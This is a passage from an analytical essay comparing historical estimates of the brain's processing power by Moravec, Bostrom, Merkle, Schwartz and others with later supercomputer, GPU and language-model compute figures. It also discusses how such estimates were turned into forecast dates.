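The next table ranks the assumptions by how much each contributes to the gap of 4.4 orders of magnitude between Moravec's 1988 total and Bostrom's. It uses Carlsmith's range of 0.1 to 1 Hz as the best current estimate of the average firing rate.

| Assumption | Orders added | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate of 100 Hz instead of 0.1 to 1 Hz | 2 to 3 | Measurement |
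| Scale factor of 100,000 instead of 10,000 | 1 | Measuring the retina, if volume is the right basis |
| 5×10^14 synapses instead of 10^14 | 0.7 | Measurement |
| Five operations per event instead of one | 0.7 | Deciding what the machine must reproduce |
| Counting synaptic events instead of the retina's function | –1 to 0 | Deciding what the machine must reproduce |

The last entry is zero or negative because an estimate based on synapse count and a realistic firing rate is no higher than Moravec's 1998 total. With 10^14 synapses and one operation per event, the estimate is 10^14 operations per second at 1 Hz and 10^13 at 0.1 Hz. The column adds up to 4.4 at either rate because lowering the rate raises the first entry by as much as it reduces the last.

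Most of the gap therefore comes from quantities that can be measured. The size of the retina is the easiest to check, and correcting it more than cancels Moravec's tenfold increase. Synapse numbers and firing rates are harder to check, though no plausible average firing rate is close to 100 Hz.

Measurement can't fully determine the scale factor, because researchers would still have to know which quantity increases in proportion to processing power. Carlsmith's factors range from 1,000 to 1,000,000, so the choice among them could affect the estimate as much as the error in the firing rate.

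The choice between copying the brain's function and copying its mechanism adds surprisingly little to the spread. Bostrom estimated the power needed to simulate every neuron, but he included little of the neuron's mechanism, only five bits for each arriving pulse, so his high total comes mostly from the firing rate he assumed. Forecasters who included more of the mechanism got totals well above his.

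### Estimates outside the range

A few estimates of the period were below 10^13. Freitas's conversion to FLOP/s gave about 10^12, as did the low end of Merkle's retina calculation. More estimates were above 10^17, including the top of Malickas's range, 10^18.

In *The New Connectionism*, published the same year as *Mind Children*, the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz (1988) estimated 10^18 arithmetic operations per second. He assumed 10^11 neurons with 10,000 synapses each. Every hundredth of a second, a neuron would combine one byte of input from each synapse with four bytes describing that synapse's recent state, which he put very roughly at 10 million arithmetic operations per neuron per second. That is ten operations per synapse per update, twice Bostrom's later figure. Schwartz also assumed twice as many synapses as Bostrom, with the same update rate, so his total is four times Bostrom's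 unrounded one.

Schwartz also estimated that the brain's neurons send one another 10^13 bits per second. He counted each pulse once, as it left the neuron, and assumed a rate of 100 pulses per second. His figures for the same brain at the same firing rate were therefore 10^13 or 10^18, depending on whether he counted the signals or the work of processing them. He called his figures exceedingly coarse, and thought a rate many orders of magnitude below 10^18 might be enough if researchers could discover the logical content of the brain's activity.

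The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski and the philosopher Patricia Churchland put a bee's brain at about 10^13 floating-point operations per second in *Computation in the Age of Neuroscience* (1993). They called the estimate rough and conservative, yet it equals Moravec's 1988 figure for a human. Sandberg and Bostrom give a honeybee about 950,000 neurons, so each would perform roughly 10 million operations per second, as in Schwartz's estimate. At that rate, a human brain with 10^11 neurons would again need about 10^18 operations per second.

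Simulating the electrical behaviour of each cell takes far more computation. In an April 1985 *Byte* article, quoted by a contributor to Physics Forums, John Stevens described simulating one retinal nerve cell for 10 milliseconds. This would require solving about 500 linked equations 100 times, which he thought would take a Cray supercomputer at least several minutes. If that means three minutes at 100 million operations per second, simulating one second of the cell's activity would take about 2×10^12 operations, or 2,000 times Moravec's estimate for the whole retina. Stevens may have overstated the time, since three minutes allows about 360,000 operations for each equation at each step. Even with a thousand times less work per equation, the single cell would need twice Moravec's figure.

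In *Re: Lilliputian Posthumans*, Leitl (1998) raised much the same objection when another member of a mailing list relied on Moravec's figure of 10^13. A good personal computer of the day could perform about 10^9 operations per second, which Leitl called "distinctly underpowered" for running even one anatomically correct neuron in real time. That implies more than 10^20 operations per second for 10^11 neurons, in line with the total he had given a year earlier. In 1998 Moravec still considered 10^9 operations per second enough for all 100 million neurons in the retina. Their estimates per neuron differed by at least eight orders of magnitude, mainly because Leitl wanted to reproduce the cell's anatomy, while Moravec wanted to reproduce only its output.

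## How an estimate became a date, and what later hardware showed

Forecasters turned a brain estimate into a date by working out how many times the speed of a present computer would have to double to reach it:

years to wait = log2(required speed ÷ present speed) × doubling time

Bostrom started from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, which performed 1.5×10^12 operations per second. Moravec's estimate of 10^14 is 67 times as much, or about six doublings. These would take six years if each doubling took twelve months, and nine years if each took eighteen.

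| Required speed | Doublings | Date at 12 months each | Date at 18 months each | Bostrom's dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 | 6.1 | start of 2004 | start of 2007 | 2004 to 2008 |
| 10^17 | 16.0 | end of 2013 | end of 2021 | 2015 to 2024 |
| 2.5×10^17 | 17.3 | spring 2015 | end of 2023 | – |

Bostrom's dates for 10^17 are slightly too late for that figure, but they fit his unrounded product of 2.5×10^17, so he probably calculated them before rounding.

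A thousandfold disagreement about the brain's processing power amounts to ten doublings, which moves the date by only 10 to 15 years. Someone who mainly wanted to know whether the hardware would arrive within a lifetime could tolerate that. For the higher target, uncertainty about the doubling time mattered almost as much, since it alone could move the date from 2015 to 2024.

This tolerance depended on steady growth. Bostrom doubted that Moore's law had much predictive power beyond about 2012, and his dates for the higher target all fell later than that. If growth had stopped in 2012, a thousandfold error in the estimate of the brain's processing power could have determined whether hardware ever became sufficient.

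### Dates for a cheap machine

Bostrom's dates were for the best experimental supercomputers. He thought AI researchers might have to wait up to another decade for machines that fast. Moravec and Kurzweil usually asked when an ordinary buyer could afford one, which is a much harder target. Bostrom mentioned a supercomputer on order for $94 million. A $1,000 computer with the same speed per dollar would be 94,000 times slower. Catching up would take 16 or 17 doublings, or 17 to 25 years at Bostrom's rates.

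Moravec recalled in 2004 how his target had changed. In 1974 he thought an Apollo-scale effort could connect a million microprocessors and reach 10^12 operations per second in about ten years, for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he hoped for a supercomputer in about twenty years. In *Mind Children* he predicted 10^13 operations per second from a $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030, and in *Robot* he predicted 10^14 from a $1,000 computer by about 2030. The later forecast required a hundred times as much computing per dollar, but the date hardly changed because computing prices had fallen faster in the 1990s than he had expected.

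In his Edge talk of about 2001, Kurzweil expected $1,000 of computing to match the brain in "about twenty years". His estimate of the brain's processing power was 200 times Moravec's, but his date was about a decade earlier than Moravec's. Their different expectations about the price of computing therefore affected their dates more than their different brain estimates did.

In the 1998 commentary on Moravec's paper, reader David Villa asked why someone shouldn't spend $20 million on a supercomputer for AI sooner, if only to prove that human-level intelligence was possible. Moravec replied that the full investment would be hundreds of millions of dollars and that hardly anyone with that much money saw the need. He preferred working patiently towards AI around 2020 to campaigning for a crash project that might bring it a few years earlier.

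Another reader, Dan Clemmensen, thought specialised hardware might bring the date forward. He guessed that a reprogrammable $20 chip could do the work of one of Deep Blue's 256 chess evaluators, so a desktop computer with less than $6,000 of extra parts could match the whole machine. Moravec answered that such advantages were often temporary. Modems, for example, had needed special chips until ordinary processors became fast enough to do the job in software.

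The speed of later graphics chips supported Clemmensen's side of this exchange. Foresight Institute's *HEPP* quotes a 2007 forecast that a $1,000 machine would reach about 3×10^13 operations per second around 2020. That figure was a compromise between Moravec's two totals. Two years later, the forecaster was surprised to find graphics cards offering a couple of trillion FLOP/s for about $500. A hobbyist could then have reached the target, though with about $8,000 worth of cards rather than a $1,000 machine.

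Moravec's original date of about 2030 still looks reasonable. Nvidia's RTX 3080, which went on sale in September 2020 at $699, has a rated peak of about 3×10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. The RTX 5080, released in January 2025 at $999, has a peak of about 5.6×10^13, over half of Moravec's 10^14.

Kurzweil's date for cheap hardware was too early. The $999 card falls short of his 2×10^16 operations per second by a factor of about 350. Nvidia also advertises 1.8×10^15 for it, but with 4-bit numbers, which can take only sixteen values, and a shortcut that skips zeros. Even that figure is eleven times too low, and one further doubling by late 2026 would not have closed the gap. At 32-bit precision, computing per dollar has doubled only about every four years since 2009, so much of the recent progress in AI chips comes from using less precise numbers.

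### When supercomputers reached each estimate

The TOP500 list ranks supercomputers twice a year by their speed on Linpack, a test that involves solving a large set of linear equations. Scores are in FLOP/s with 64-bit (double-precision) numbers.

IBM's Blue Gene/L reached 1.37×10^14 floating-point operations per second on TOP500's June 2005 list, according to its *Highlights* (2005). That October, Bostrom added a postscript noting that a computer had exceeded Moravec's estimate. By TOP500's November list, Blue Gene/L had reached 2.8×10^14. IBM's Roadrunner was the first computer to pass 10^15, as TOP500 (2008) announced. Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in November 2011, and the American machine Summit exceeded 10^17, according to TOP500 (2018).

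| Speed | First listed machine to exceed it | List | Score (64-bit FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^14 (Moravec, 1998) | Blue Gene/L | June 2005 | 1.37×10^14 |
| 10^15 | Roadrunner | June 2008 | 1.03×10^15 |
| 10^16 (Merkle's synapse count) | K computer | November 2011 | 1.05×10^16 |
| 10^17 (Bostrom's upper figure) | Summit | June 2018 | 1.22×10^17 |

Both of Bostrom's forecasts for supercomputers were correct. The record passed 10^14 between 2004 and 2008 and 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. From his starting point to Summit, speed doubled about every 15 months, the middle of his range.

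Growth has since slowed. China's LineShine took first place in June 2026 with a score of 2.198×10^18, about 80% of its theoretical peak (TOP500, *LineShine Debuts at No. 1*, 2026). That is 18 times Summit's score eight years earlier, or one doubling every 23 months. LineShine still led the November list (Xinhua, *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking*, 2026).

LineShine's Linpack score is 22 times Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 FLOP/s, but Linpack is a favorable test. The machine also leads the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient ranking, which tests calculations that spend much more of their time fetching data from memory. It scores only 2.2×10^16 FLOP/s there, a hundredth of its Linpack score, and no listed machine has reached 10^17. Brain simulations also spend much of their time moving data, so the lower score may better indicate how fast they would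 run.

The TOP500 is also no longer a good guide to the hardware available for AI. The November 2026 list had only 27 new systems, the fewest in its history. In *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026), Shilov links this to AI data centres buying up new hardware. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the peak speed of a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips as 7.2×10^17 operations per second with 4-bit numbers. That is a peak of 10^16 operations per second for each chip, the same as Merkle's total for the brain from counting synapses. The forecasters didn't specify a precision, so they left open whether a 4-bit operation should count the same as a 64-bit one.

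These milestones test the forecasts of computer speed but not the brain estimates, because a computer reaches 10^14 on the same day whether the brain's processing power is 10^14 or 10^17. Bostrom noted in 2005 that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI had accompanied the hardware. That is only weak evidence against Moravec's figure, since nobody had suitable software and the laboratories had bought their supercomputers for other work.

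Bostrom hoped for a more direct test from Blue Brain, a project that IBM and a Swiss university began in 2005. It aimed to simulate 10,000 neurons in detail on a machine performing 2.28×10^13 FLOP/s. If the same approach reproduced a whole human brain, the speed of the computer running it would be an upper bound on the computing needed for human intelligence. Bostrom put the whole-brain requirement at 2×10^19, but scaling Blue Brain's speed up to his own figure of 10^11 neurons gives 2.3×10^20. Nobody has yet built a working simulation of a whole human brain.

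### Whether speed was the right thing to forecast

Soon after Merkle circulated his 1989 estimate, Thomas Donaldson raised the basic objection that a general measure of computing power has little meaning. He thought he might find reasons to doubt the figure by as much as a factor of ten, but called that trivial compared with the question of what the figure meant. A computer needs software and a suitable arrangement of its parts as well as raw power, and one designed for a particular problem can outperform another of similar complexity on that problem but do worse on a different one.

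Merkle agreed that software and design were necessary, but expected researchers to solve both problems. With detailed enough images of a brain, they could work out what each small region does, reproduce it, and connect the pieces in the same pattern without understanding the whole pattern. He also treated the brain as proof of what a machine of a given capacity can achieve. A device with a million times the brain's capacity, designed for a task the brain already performs, should do that task a million times faster.

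Merkle's second argument works only if engineers can copy whatever makes the brain efficient, and he acknowledged this by assuming that he could "peek at your design and steal the good ideas". Without the design, extra capacity might achieve very little. So he estimated how much hardware would be enough with the right design, but not when engineers would have that design. That was significant enough for Merkle, who wanted people to consider, before such machines existed, who would set their tasks.

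In 1998 Hanson suggested that many fields of AI lacked knowledge more than speed. He also said that if Moravec was right that hardware set the pace, funders could dismiss most researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. Moravec answered with a simple model in which a researcher and a 100-MIPS computer each cost $100,000 a year, the cost of computing halves annually, and human-level AI needs 100 million MIPS. A thousand researchers, each with a $100,000 machine, would have enough power in year 20. Ten researchers, each with a $10 million machine, would have it in year 14, but Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error to use it.

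Hanson pointed out that Moravec's model left out how many trials it would take to develop AI and how quickly a given number of researchers could complete them. If adding researchers never made each one less productive, he wrote, the best plan would be to stop all research and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would accept that plan, but it was consistent with Moravec's model. Predicting when AI will arrive requires estimating the research needed as well as the hardware, and neither man had an estimate of the research.

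Duch raised a similar objection about structure, arguing that a machine needed not only speed but also a way to represent complex knowledge, time and space. Japan's Fifth Generation project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would perform each second, and he thought little had come of the project. He considered chess relatively simple to represent, the board game Go harder, and everyday thinking harder still.

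Moravec replied by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only about a thousand times smaller than a person's, while he thought the computers used in AI had been a hundred million times too weak. He also pointed to robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s but were now driving across the country. The mouse comparison is a good argument that scale matters, which Duch had already granted, but it doesn't show that scale is enough. The robots' progress doesn't show this either, because they had gained better programs as well as faster computers.

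The game of Go later provided a partial test. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by combining search with neural networks trained to evaluate positions. It needed both far more computing power than earlier Go programs and a different structure, so both men could claim some support from it.

### Running a system and training it

The dates also left out the computing needed to train a system, as opposed to running it. The early forecasters expected machines to learn but paid little attention to how much computing this would take. Bostrom suggested that a machine could learn as a child does. Twenty years of such learning at 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second would take roughly 6×10^22 to 6×10^25 operations. Kurzweil expected machines to complete a twenty-year education in weeks or days. If each lesson took the same amount of computing, that would require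 a computer hundreds or thousands of times faster than one that learned at human speed.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, treats the two requirements separately. It puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 10^25 floating-point operations. At their Linpack speeds, Roadrunner would have needed about 310 years to perform that many, and Blue Gene/L, which had already passed Moravec's estimate, more than 1,100. Summit would have taken two and a half years and LineShine under two months. Lower precision would shorten all these times on suitable hardware, but a laboratory in 2005 could not have trained such a system even if its researchers had known how.

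*GATE* bases its estimate of the computing needed to run a system on Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s, or about 3×10^22 operations a year. It assumes that AI will be less efficient than the brain, so it raises the requirement for the hardest tasks to 10^24 operations a year, or about 3×10^16 FLOP/s. It allows for an error of a factor of 100 in either direction. The model also lets developers make up for some reduction in training with more computing at run time.

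### What a leading model uses while running

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Epoch AI counts two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each of the model's adjustable numbers that it uses for that token. Consulting earlier text, a step called attention, takes additional operations. Epoch AI assumes that a user expects at least 35 tokens per second, so the minimum is:

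2 × active parameters × 35 = operations per second

Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model that anyone can download, has about a trillion parameters and uses about 32 billion of them for each token. At 35 tokens per second, that comes to 2.2×10^12 operations per second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses about 49 billion parameters per token, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model's most intensive mode matches the best closed models on many measures of reasoning. The companies that make those closed models don't publish the models' sizes, but a commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that Anthropic's Mythos might use 800 billion.

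A model also has to process the user's request. The last column in the table assumes an 8,000-token request and a 1,000-token answer, and averages the work over the 29 seconds needed to generate the answer.

| Model | Active parameters | Writing only (per second) | Reading and writing (per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 32 billion | 2.2×10^12 | 2×10^13 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 3.4×10^12 | 3×10^13 |
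| Mythos (a guess) | 800 billion | 5.6×10^13 | 5×10^14 |

These figures leave out the operations used for attention. Epoch AI's fuller calculation for Kimi implies up to about 4×10^13 operations per second, twice the figure in the table, and longer documents would raise it further. A leading model therefore uses roughly 10^13 to 10^15 operations per second for each user. Moravec's 10^14 is in the middle of that range, while Kurzweil's and Bostrom's figures are well above it.

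The match with Moravec's figure partly reflects the choice of speed. Thirty-five tokens per second is about ten times as fast as people talk, so a model writing at a conversational pace would need a tenth as much processing power. A thousand copies working together on one problem would need a thousand times as much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* points out that one model on one group of processors might hold conversations as a hundred different virtual friends, and the hardware's total processing power doesn't show how many systems to count. Epoch AI also finds that moving data takes longer than calculating when a model writes an answer, so arithmetic isn't always the main demand on the hardware.

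Language models and brains also do different tasks. A language model answering a question doesn't have to control a body or process continuous vision and hearing, and it draws on far more text than any person could read. It can outperform people at some work and fail at things they find easy, so the computing power it needs isn't the amount needed to do everything a brain does.

Even if a model matched people at every task, researchers could not tell from it how much computing the brain does. If it ran on 10^14 operations per second, then 10^14 would be enough for human abilities, as Moravec claimed. Simulating every neuron could still take Bostrom's 10^17, because the model might produce the same results in a completely different way. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* uses 10^16 FLOP/s as its standard brain, but only as a convenient unit, and doesn't claim that a computer running at that speed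 would reproduce a human mind.
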